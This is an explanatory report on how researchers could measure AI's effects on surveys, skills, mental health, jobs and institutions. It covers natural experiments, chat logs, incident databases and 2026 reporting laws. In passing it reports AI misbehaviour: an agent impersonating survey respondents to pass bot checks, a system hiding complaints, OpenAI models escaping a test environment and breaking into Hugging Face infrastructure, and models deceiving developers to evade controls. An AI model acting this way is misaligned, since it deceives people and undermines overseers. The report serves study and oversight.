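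### When AI answers the survey

That ambiguity is part of a larger difficulty, which is that AI can alter the instruments researchers would use to detect its effects. The history of overdoses has no real equivalent. An epidemic can overload a toxicology laboratory and delay its results, but the fentanyl in the roofer's blood doesn't cause the instruments to misidentify it.

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that takes online surveys. It takes on a persona with an age, education and political outlook, keeps track of its earlier answers and writes in a matching style. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which researchers use to weed out careless people and bots. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses could have reversed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. So few could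 have been enough because the races were close, and a lead of one percentage point in a poll of 1,500 people is 15 people.

Westwood showed what an agent could do but didn't measure how often people use one that way. In a separate study by Simone Zhang and colleagues, about a third of participants on an online research platform admitted using AI to help answer open-ended questions. But online surveys had bad data before respondents used AI. In a 2022 experiment by Pew, 12% of adults under 30 in an online opt-in survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

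AI-written answers do the most damage to surveys about AI. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people surveyed depend on AI, and half of those 200 let an assistant fill in the questionnaire. If the assistant answers as a typical person who doesn't depend on AI would, the survey counts only 100 dependent people. If dependence then spreads to 300 people and 220 of them let an assistant answer, the survey counts 80. The measured rate falls from 10% to 8% while the true rate rises from 20% to 30%.

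Exams and public consultations are both vulnerable to AI-written text that readers mistake for human work. In 2024 Peter Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised exams at the University of Reading. Markers missed 94% of them, and on average gave them higher marks than real students got. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model that was primitive even then to submit 1,001 comments to a US government consultation on Medicaid in Idaho. The generated comments made up more than half of the total before he withdrew them, and people who tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance.

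Officials can be misinformed without anyone intending to deceive them. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a person who values a forest but has little time, and asks an AI to draft a comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates the person's position, officials receive a comment from a real resident but get the wrong idea of what that resident wants.

AI also makes detection easier. Charlotin has built an automated checker that finds fabricated references before a document reaches a court. In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025, an AI system suggested improvements to vague or unprofessional reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reviews. Software could also search every ruling a court has issued in ten years for similar cases with different outcomes, which would take people far too long.

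Which effect prevails probably depends on whether answers can be checked against an independent record. A citation checker works because publishers keep lists of real cases. Exams in supervised halls and door-to-door interviews also remain fairly safe. But online surveys have no list of sincere opinions to check against, so their designers must keep inventing tests that people pass and AI fails. The performance of Westwood's agent suggests that many current tests no longer work.

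### Indices of democracy and trust

Several organisations already publish yearly scores for the health of institutions. One of the largest projects, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate each country on questions such as whether its government obeys the courts. It usually seeks at least five experts per question. Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem also asks them to rate imaginary countries. If one expert gives an imaginary country a 2 and another gives it a 3, a statistical model adjusts their ratings of real countries to account for the difference.

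The correction can't remove a bias that all the experts share. In 2024 Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings with more objective facts, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. The facts showed little worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade, while the ratings showed a clear one. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have grown more pessimistic, perhaps because of news coverage. V-Dem researchers replied that they had found little sign of growing pessimism, and that the objective facts can miss subtler damage, because a government can control the press and still hold elections on schedule. If AI slowly eroded an institution's capacity, the two methods would probably disagree about that too.

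Even an undisputed fall in democracy scores would not show what caused it. V-Dem's worldwide averages were already declining years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and wars, inflation and elected leaders have affected them since. Most countries also got chatbots at about the same time, which makes it hard to compare countries with and without them.

Trust has a similar history. In 1958, 73% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time, and by spring 2022 about 20% did, according to Pew. Trust is also an ambiguous measure of an institution's quality. It should fall when people discover that a court is unreliable, and in Christiano's scenario it could rise because a system has learned to hide complaints.

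### A forecast with borrowed numbers

Without measurements of AI's effect on institutions, anyone who wants to forecast a decline has to take the rates from somewhere else. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models an institution's capacity to question the recommendations of a highly advanced AI. In words, the main equation is:

**next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated to AI − 0.09 if people leave the capacity unused)**

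An institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, so after ten years it has about 16% of what it started with. Sahoo estimates that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. At the lowest rates Sahoo tests, 3% and 2%, the institution would still have 60% of its original capacity after ten years, and the loss would become irreversible after 40 to 50 years. At the highest rates, it would become irreversible after 8 to 12 years.

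The rates come from research on other settings, including factories that outsourced work, privatised British prisons and Pentagon contracting. One source for the loss from disuse is a 2009 article, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is about memory over seconds. Sahoo acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the rates but argues that the endpoint is the same in every scenario. That is less informative than it seems, because the equation is open to Jedlička's objection. It has no term that could raise capacity, such as one for hiring and training new analysts.

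Sahoo also proposes observable signs, such as how often officials challenge an AI recommendation. If challenges fell from 8% of recommendations to 2%, officials might have stopped checking, or the recommendations might have improved. To tell which, an auditor could slip known errors into the recommendations and count how many the officials catch.

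## Comparison groups and changing products

If officials catch fewer planted errors than they did a year ago, an auditor knows their checking has got worse, but not that AI is the reason. To establish whether it is, she would need to compare them with a similar office that uses AI less.

Without an unexposed group for comparison, researchers can miss the cause of a disease. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose imagined a country where everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Smoking could not explain why some people there got lung cancer and others did not, because they all smoked the same amount. Researchers comparing patients with healthy people would find only what made some smokers more susceptible, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

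The formula for the attributable fraction fails for the same reason, because it needs a relative risk. Downey (2023), in *Smoking Causes Cancer*, points out that two percentages are enough to calculate one. If 20% of the population smokes, and 80% of lung cancer patients do, then smokers are four times as common among patients as in the population, and non-smokers are a quarter as common:

**RR = (80/20) / (20/80) = 4 / 0.25 = 16**

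At that relative risk, smoking causes 75% of lung cancer cases. If 99% of people smoked, it would cause 94% of them, but only about six in every 10,000 lung cancer patients would be non-smokers. A hospital with 500 lung cancer patients would probably have no non-smokers among them. If everyone smoked, smoking would cause its largest share of cases, but nobody could calculate a relative risk from that population, because the lung cancer rate among non-smokers would be zero divided by zero.

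Rose also gave the real example of soft drinking water, which some researchers suspected of increasing deaths from heart disease. They found no relationship within Scotland, where all the water is soft, but a strong one across Britain, where some places have hard water. Comparing places can therefore reveal a cause that comparing neighbours would miss. But Scotland differs from southern England in more than its water, and Marmot notes in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that researchers traditionally distrust such comparisons because the people who fall ill in a place may not be the ones who were exposed.

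AI use is not yet universal. In a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But 73% of respondents without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. Comparing users with non-users therefore also means comparing people with different levels of education.

### Comparisons without non-users

Rose's example depends on everyone smoking the same amount. When Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed British doctors in the 1950s, the death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. Even without any non-smokers, the difference between light and heavy smokers would have suggested that tobacco was a cause. But a researcher who used light smokers as the baseline would have understated the harm by missing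 the 40 extra deaths per 100,000 among light smokers.

Hours of AI use are a much worse measure of dose than cigarettes smoked, because the effect depends so much on how people use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* avoids this problem by comparing tasks instead of people. On the mathematics platform ALEKS, a student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but has to move parts of a plot on the screen to answer a graph problem. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, and there was no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who presumably have less freedom to use AI.

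In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a 95% interval from 2% to 44%. If 60% of students would otherwise have got a question right, that is a fall to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. It is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the students that would have these opposite effects.

The researchers did not observe AI use directly, though, and four of the five work for the company that owns ALEKS. Their method would also miss any harm common to both kinds of problem, such as a general loss of patience. It also depends on AI being bad at graph problems. Once students have AI that can read a plot and operate a browser, they can use it for both kinds, and the comparison will fail because there will be no unexposed group, just as there is none in Rose's imaginary country where everyone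 smokes.

Another option is to pay people to stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial with 2,895 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked the sites. People who took the longer break were less lonely and socialized more. Because the assignment was random, the result can't be explained by lonely people choosing to use chatbots more. The surveys on AI companions couldn't rule out that explanation, which was their main weakness.

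But everyone in the trial had agreed to stop using AI for $40 a week, so it probably left out the people most attached to their assistants. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have affected their answers. And two weeks is too short to show whether a student who has stopped writing her own essays would recover the skill.

Finding volunteers for trials that require working without AI may get harder. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has been measuring how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks with it and some without. METR (2026) reports that a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who joined. METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up, since the developers whom AI helps most may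 be the most likely to refuse. A trial of dependence on AI would have a similar bias, because the most dependent people would stay away.

### People who don't use AI

In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Harsh Parikh and colleagues argue that many people who don't use AI are still exposed to it, though this report has so far treated them as unexposed. They call this ambient exposure, as opposed to personal exposure, and borrow both terms from research on air pollution. A man who has never opened a chatbot may wait longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked his case as less urgent. Researchers can compare a smoggy city with a clean one, but an update to a widely used model can affect people in every city at once.

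One person's use of AI can also affect other people. Suppose half the pupils in a school use a chatbot for homework. Their teachers see polished work, assume the class has understood, and move on too soon. In the exam, the users score six points lower than they would have in a school without chatbots, and the non-users score four points lower. A researcher who compares the two groups finds a loss of two points, although the average pupil has lost five.

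Comparing whole schools would reveal the full loss if some similar schools had hardly any chatbot use. Researchers can compare whole countries in the same way when a company releases a product in some of them first. In 2023 the petition website Change.org introduced a tool that drafts petitions with AI. People in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October, 11 weeks before people in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses this delay as a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researchers' control that creates groups they can compare.

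They collected 1.5 million petitions and subtracted the change in Australia from the change in the first three countries over the same weeks. They estimated that the tool lengthened the typical petition by 54 words, about half its previous length of 110 words.

The tool also made petitions 23% more similar to one another. Independent raters judged petitions from people with access to be better written and more persuasive, but those petitions did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. Corpus and colleagues could see the growing similarity only by comparing many petitions, since each one may look fine by itself. The similarity might do harm if officials take petitions less seriously when they all sound alike, but the study did not test this.

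This method assumes that petitions in all four countries would have followed the same trend without the tool, as they had before it arrived. It measures only the tool's effect, not the effect of AI in general, because Australians could already write petitions with ChatGPT. It also doesn't work for a product that launches everywhere on the same day.

### A study of chatbots and depression

Parikh and colleagues raise another problem with estimating the effect of "using a chatbot". Everyone in the treatment group of a drug trial takes the same pill, but a chatbot adapts to its user. One teenager might get an hour of help with chemistry while another gets an hour of agreement that his friends are against him. The average effect could be zero even if the first teenager benefits and the second suffers. One answer is to randomise how the chatbot behaves, as Kirk and colleagues did when they varied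 how strongly it sought a relationship with its users.

Parikh and colleagues also outline a study of whether long-term chatbot use causes depression. It would enrol people aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis of depression and track their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and device logs. A case would be anyone who received a diagnosis of depression or scored at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a standard depression questionnaire for adolescents.

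The researchers could not simply compare heavy users with everyone else. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on depression, but that teenagers with few friends are more likely both to use them heavily and to become depressed. The results for 10,000 teenagers might look like this:

| Group | Heavy users who became depressed | Other teenagers who became depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Few friends | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
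| More friends | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 350 of 7,000 (5%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 2,000 (12.5%) | 550 of 8,000 (6.9%) |

In the bottom row, heavy users have 1.8 times the risk of depression, but the rows above show that chatbot use makes no difference among teenagers with similar numbers of friends. This is *confounding*, in which something else affects both the exposure and the outcome. Researchers would have to record friendships, family income, social media use and earlier mental health, and they could still miss an important confounder.

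Another risk is *reverse causation*, in which the outcome leads to the exposure. A girl who begins to feel low in March might start talking to a chatbot at night in April and be diagnosed in June. A study that excluded teenagers with an earlier diagnosis would still include her. Asking participants about their mood every month would help, because the researchers could see that her low mood came first.

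However, causation may run both ways, as Li and colleagues point out about isolation. Adjusting for the girl's mood in May could then hide harm done by her conversations with the chatbot in April, just as adjusting for depression could hide the harm of loneliness. If researchers ignored her mood, they would attribute sadness to the chatbot that it did not cause.

Statisticians can handle this by reweighting the data. If three-quarters of teenagers with low mood use a chatbot heavily the following month, researchers count each of the remaining quarter four times and each heavy user one and a third times. They do the equivalent for teenagers in a better mood. Low mood then no longer predicts heavy use in the reweighted data, so researchers can compare heavy users with others without adjusting for mood, which could hide any harm that chatbots do by lowering it. But this works only if the researchers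 have measured everything important that leads teenagers to use chatbots heavily.

Interpreting even a correct estimate would require knowing what chatbot use replaced. An hour with a chatbot will probably have a worse effect if it replaces sleep than if it replaces scrolling through social media.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking for events that change people's use of AI for reasons unrelated to their mood. One such event occurred in Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for most of April 2023 after the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, while use of tools to get around the block rose. Outages can serve the same purpose. Qiang Cheng,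 Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares fell when ChatGPT was down.

Such interruptions are good evidence of how much people rely on AI day to day, but they are too short to show a slow effect on depression or judgment. A longer ban gives people more time to find a way around it.

### Studying a product that keeps changing

A study that followed teenagers' use of ChatGPT throughout 2025 would have covered several versions of the product. In January, its main model was GPT-4o. In April, OpenAI released an update that made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, and by October OpenAI had improved ChatGPT's replies in conversations about suicide. If daily users had become more depressed by December, researchers would have had difficulty telling which version was responsible.

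Product changes would be a bigger problem for longer studies. Dockery and colleagues' study of air pollution lasted 14 to 16 years, but ChatGPT has existed for only four. Publication adds further delay. Corpus and colleagues' paper appeared two years after the rollout it describes, when far more capable models were available.

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses that are more and less open to AI before and after ChatGPT's release, and it has the same difficulty. Since 2022, the models have improved, more students have adopted them, and instructors have changed their rules and grading. Any of these changes could alter the effect, so an average over the whole period may not describe any one year well.

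Asbestos took much longer to cause visible harm. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, so deaths in Britain were still rising long after imports had peaked. But because the mineral stayed the same, a study of men who had breathed it in the 1930s still helped researchers understand the risk to men breathing it in the 1960s. If ChatGPT caused a disease with a delay of 30 years, the first cases would appear in the 2050s among people who had used a model that disappeared in the 2020s. By then, a great many people would have been exposed to its successors, because adoption is so fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release.

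Some harms from AI may appear quickly. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people did worse without AI after a single short session with it. Researchers can publish results on such effects while the model is still in use if they work fast.

A result about a retired model still applies if newer models share the feature that caused the harm. The Turkish pupils who practised with GPT-4 in 2023 probably learned less because it gave them answers. Current models give answers too, and more reliably, so the result probably still holds for an ordinary chatbot. But we can learn little about a later model from an estimate of how often an early one mishandled conversations about suicide, because companies have worked on that problem.

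Repeating the short experiment with each new model is one way to check whether results from a longer study of an older model still apply. If pupils who practise with the latest chatbot still do 17% worse in the exam, the older results become more credible. Regulators accept a similar argument for flu vaccines, whose strains change regularly. They don't require a new trial of whether each year's version prevents illness, because the manufacturer makes it in the same way and regulators understand how it works. Researchers don't yet understand as much about how a chatbot might make someone dependent, so it is harder to know which changes matter.

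Old results also remain relevant to people who used the old model. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, but doctors still need to know what it does, and a court hearing a case about a death in 2025 will need evidence about the model the person used.

Replacing a model can even help researchers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Users had not chosen the date, so a change in their well-being that week is unlikely to have caused the switch. With access to the company's records, researchers could have compared people who had confided in GPT-4o with people who had used it for spreadsheets. They would have had to follow both groups for months, because someone may feel miserable for a week after losing a companion and still be better off without it.

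### 1.5 million missing jobs

When researchers have no unexposed group, they often compare the present with a projection of past trends. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, used this method to estimate that the United States was missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. The country had about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if employment had kept to its path from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

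Nobody can list the missing workers, just as nobody can list the patients whose deaths are attributable to drug resistance. Most did not lose a job; an employer decided not to hire, and the person who would have been hired never heard about it. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the estimated gap is growth that did not happen.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, had earlier calculated a shortfall of about 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, using the trend from 2015 to 2019. Employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year in that period. Those were years of steady expansion, whereas the period from 2005 to 2019 includes a severe recession. Assuming growth of 1.4% a year would have made Levanon's shortfall more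 than a million smaller. The two estimates also seem to cover somewhat different jobs, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference.

Neither trend shows why the jobs are missing. The November estimate comes with two caveats: higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and companies may still be correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic. Levanon replies that the information sector, where people usually say the over-hiring happened, accounts for less than a tenth of his gap. He also argues that a temporary disturbance should fade, while this gap is widening. The widening is some evidence for a lasting cause, but high interest rates could keep discouraging employers for as long as they last.

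Comparing industries gives better evidence than a single national trend. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. *You're (not) Hired*, a paper on the US Census Bureau's site, finds that hiring of young workers fell in the industries most exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Hiring as a share of young people employed had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because these industries employed fewer young people by then.

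The timing of that fall suggests AI was responsible, but a stricter comparison in the paper gives some evidence that employment and hiring had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic, more than two years before ChatGPT. AI can't have caused the early part of that change, and whatever caused it may have continued after ChatGPT's release.

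## Who keeps the records: company logs, incident databases and reporting laws

Economists who disagree about why the jobs are missing can still use the same official employment figures, but no public office collects comparable figures on how people use AI. The most detailed record of a person's contact with AI is the log kept by an AI company, which largely decides who sees it. By contrast, the medical examiner who certified the roofer's death had no financial stake in fentanyl and was legally required to record the cause.

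*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem it calls *detection asymmetry*. A developer can see a dangerous conversation but usually not what happened to the user afterwards, while a doctor or teacher may see the harm without knowing about the conversation. The developer also has the least incentive to report an incident.

### What a log can show

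Like the chat logs in the suicide cases, the log of the student who drafted every essay with an assistant would record when she used it, exactly what it wrote, and probably which version of the model replied. Researchers could separate her requests for explanations from her requests for finished essays, a distinction that seems to matter more than hours of use. If she sometimes pasted in her own drafts, the log might also contain samples of her unaided writing from different years.

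But the log would not contain her exam marks, her other reasons for a bad year or anything she wrote at work five years later. It would also miss her use of another company's chatbot or a model running on her own laptop, and it would have no data on people who don't use AI. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* compares using such data to study AI's health effects to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

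Researchers could fill some of these gaps by linking logs to exam results, medical records or death certificates, but that would make the logs more intrusive.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts. Removing their names may not protect them, because a conversation can mention a street, an employer and a rare disease. This has already come up in the ongoing copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI. In November 2025 a judge ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost none of the conversations were relevant to the case, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

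If people expect officials to read their conversations, they may stop confiding in chatbots or switch to a model that keeps no log. Either change would also make the logs worse evidence.

Several designs reduce the risk:

- **Summaries.** Anthropic's Clio system uses a model to summarise conversations without identifying details, groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Analysts can study the groups without reading the conversations.
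- **Secure analysis.** England's OpenSAFELY system lets researchers run code on millions of patients' health records. They receive tables of results but never see the records, and the system publishes a log of what they ran.
- **Random noise.** If 1,204 people in a city show signs of dependence, the company might publish 1,199 or 1,207. With the right amount of noise, nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the total. This is called differential privacy.
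- **Donation.** Users download their own histories and give them to researchers. This respects their wishes, but people who are ashamed of their conversations will probably not volunteer.

Clio's summaries are probably the easiest of these for a company to accept, but researchers cannot link them to what later happened to individual users. A study of deaths or exam results needs individual records, at least inside a secure system. The company and a statistics office could both replace each person's name with the same secret code, so a third organisation could match the records without learning whose they were. An independent party would still have to check that the company had supplied all its logs.

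### How incident databases collect cases

Without access to logs, researchers often rely on two public incident databases. The AI Incident Database covers alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Contributors submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what to include. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had 1,460 incidents by about the middle of 2026. 123 named contributors had made 84% of the submissions, and most of them sent in stories they happened to read. If a few of the busiest contributors lost interest, the number of new incidents recorded could fall even if AI did more harm.

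The OECD's monitor gets clusters of articles about the same event from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Its incident count was more than six times the other database's, although the two probably draw on many of the same stories. The count is higher partly because the software processes articles in four-day windows, so if a newspaper reports a death in January and a lawsuit over it in March, the monitor may list two incidents.

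Both databases are more likely to include sudden, newsworthy harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a case must pass to be included. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and get the record to someone who will report it. Whoever runs the database then has to find the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If 90% of fatal self-driving crashes passed each stage, about 53% would reach the database. If only 20% of cases of lost skill passed each stage, about six in 100,000 would.

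Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

As with the database of fabricated citations, a raw count therefore depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm and how likely someone is to report the harm.

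### Defining the question before counting

To separate these influences, Mengesha and colleagues begin with their standard question, which specifies the people at risk, their exposure, the harmful event and the period. They adapted it from a format that doctors use for clinical questions. For the student, the question might be how many of the American undergraduates who use AI for most of their written work become unable to write a passing essay without it each academic year.

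The researchers then estimate harm and exposure separately, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory reports of vehicle crashes;
2. an estimate that combines several partial sources;
3. a plausible range from experts;
4. no estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm belongs to the second tier. The question about undergraduates might well end up in the fourth. If the experts' plausible range ran from 20,000 students to 3 million, the top would be 150 times the bottom, which exceeds the method's limit of 100 times. Mengesha and colleagues consider "no estimate" a useful finding because it shows where officials need better data.

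When there is enough evidence, the researchers compare two periods. They call a harm "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, and "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each use does more harm. A steady bias matters less in this comparison, as it does for overdose deaths. However, annual totals can hide a short spike, such as any harm from the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days.

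The method also requires somebody to suspect a harm before asking about it. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that when a harm is too diffuse or private for people to report, researchers need surveys and company data instead of incident reports.

### Reporting laws in December 2026

Governments can require reports instead of waiting for journalists, but most of the new duties concern severe events.

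| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply them | Serious incidents | In practice, not before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Their developers | Serious incidents | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm and a few other critical incidents | In force |
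| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly number of crisis referrals | First reports due from July 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Starts in January 2027 |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Companies would have two days to report the most urgent incidents, ten days for a death and 15 for most others, according to the training company AI CERTs.

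The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and public services, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The duty to report serious incidents is in a different part of the AI Act and was not itself postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it seems to cover no systems for now.

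Once these rules apply, software that decides benefit claims will probably count as high-risk. A slight bias against one group could breach fundamental rights, and the definition sets no minimum number of victims. So a diffuse harm could trigger a report if somebody noticed it. Gomez and colleagues doubt that this trigger is practical yet, because somebody must first work out which legal obligations apply and what a breach would look like in a developer's data. The student's essay writing would probably not make her assistant high-risk.

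The duty for general-purpose models covers the most capable chatbots. These rules took effect in August 2025 and their enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Regulators who have to ask companies for the number of dramatic incidents are unlikely to have a count of subtle ones.

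California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a faulty AI shopping assistant cost ten million people $150 each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but the separate purchases would probably not count as a single incident. Lost judgment is neither an injury nor property damage, so no number of cases would reach the threshold. According to Gomez and colleagues, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls is the only trigger in SB 53 that does not require harm.

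New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state's law requires the public disclosure of incident reports.

SB 243 instead requires chatbot operators to report the total number of times they referred users to crisis services, with no threshold of severity. But operators do not have to report how many users they have, so officials cannot calculate a rate. The law also covers no other kind of event.

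### Adding small failures together

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms must group computer failures that recur within six months and have the same apparent root cause. If the failures are serious enough together, the firm must report them as one major incident. The thresholds that Gomez and colleagues list include more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of over 24 hours and losses above €100,000. If a payment fault affected 30,000 customers in January, 40,000 in March and 50,000 in May, no single failure would pass the client threshold, but the combined 120,000 would.

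DORA can also apply to a bank's AI. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial firms need to make an additional report under the AI Act only when an incident involves fundamental rights. Repeated chatbot failures might therefore count together at a bank but would not at a school.

Gomez and colleagues included a similar grouping rule among their eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They tried the criteria on ten cases, including psychological harm among chatbot users and the Grok chatbot's sexualised images of people who had not consented, which users generated at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. In both of these cases, the researchers recommended escalation only after grouping many smaller harms. Neither case reached the usual cutoff, level 4 out of 5, in any category of harm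 when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no rule for combining scores. The recommendations therefore seem to have depended partly on the researchers' judgement.

Grouping also requires separate incidents. Unlike the bank's payment failures, which are each recorded, the student's loss of skill leaves no entry in any record. Gomez and colleagues call a continuing harm with no clear beginning or end a *standing condition*. If its existence alone triggered a report, reporting would never stop. They propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, in which a company continuously measures the rate of harm and reports an abnormal rise, much as banks monitor their losses from fraud.

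For example, if 0.15% of a chatbot's users normally show signs of unhealthy attachment, a regulator might require a report whenever the share stays above 0.18% for a month. With 800 million users, that rise would mean 240,000 more people showing these signs each week, but the usual 1.2 million would not trigger a report.

A slow rise could also escape notice if officials updated the baseline every year. If the tolerance were 10% and the rate of harm grew by 5% a year, no annual rise would trigger a report, although the rate would be 63% higher after ten years. A fixed baseline would trigger a report in the second year. Companies would also have to measure the same thing. OpenAI's "emotional attachment" overlaps with the "disempowerment potential" that researchers measured in conversations with Claude, but the two have different definitions.

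The EU could adopt this approach without creating a new duty, because the AI Act already requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how to analyse the data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027. It could include fixed baselines and common definitions in that guidance. This would still not cover the student's assistant unless the EU made similar rules for general-purpose models.

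### Registries, data access and surveys

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies should have to share data with independent researchers. It also calls for AI exposure registries modelled on the systems that monitor medicines for side effects.

In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of voluntary reporting of drug side effects and found that, in the typical study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Voluntary reports also work best for distinctive harms such as mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos. Heart attacks have many causes, and the maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004 after a randomised trial showed that it raised the risk of them. An AI registry based on voluntary reports would probably receive reports of delusions and suicides, but few of people's writing getting worse.

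A registry can instead enrol people because of their exposure, whether or not they are ill. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, New York's World Trade Center Health Registry enrolled more than 71,000 people who had been exposed to the disaster and followed their health for years. Such a registry has a denominator from the start. A version for AI could enrol heavy users, light users and non-users and, with their consent, link their logs to other records.

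The EU's Digital Services Act also sets a precedent for compulsory data access. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study broad risks, including risks to mental well-being. This right covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these services or it is part of one.

Adding questions about AI to existing health surveys would be cheaper, would include non-users, and would not depend on a company's cooperation. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* reports that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes. It also suggests checking survey answers against data from respondents' phones, because people often misjudge how much they use technology.

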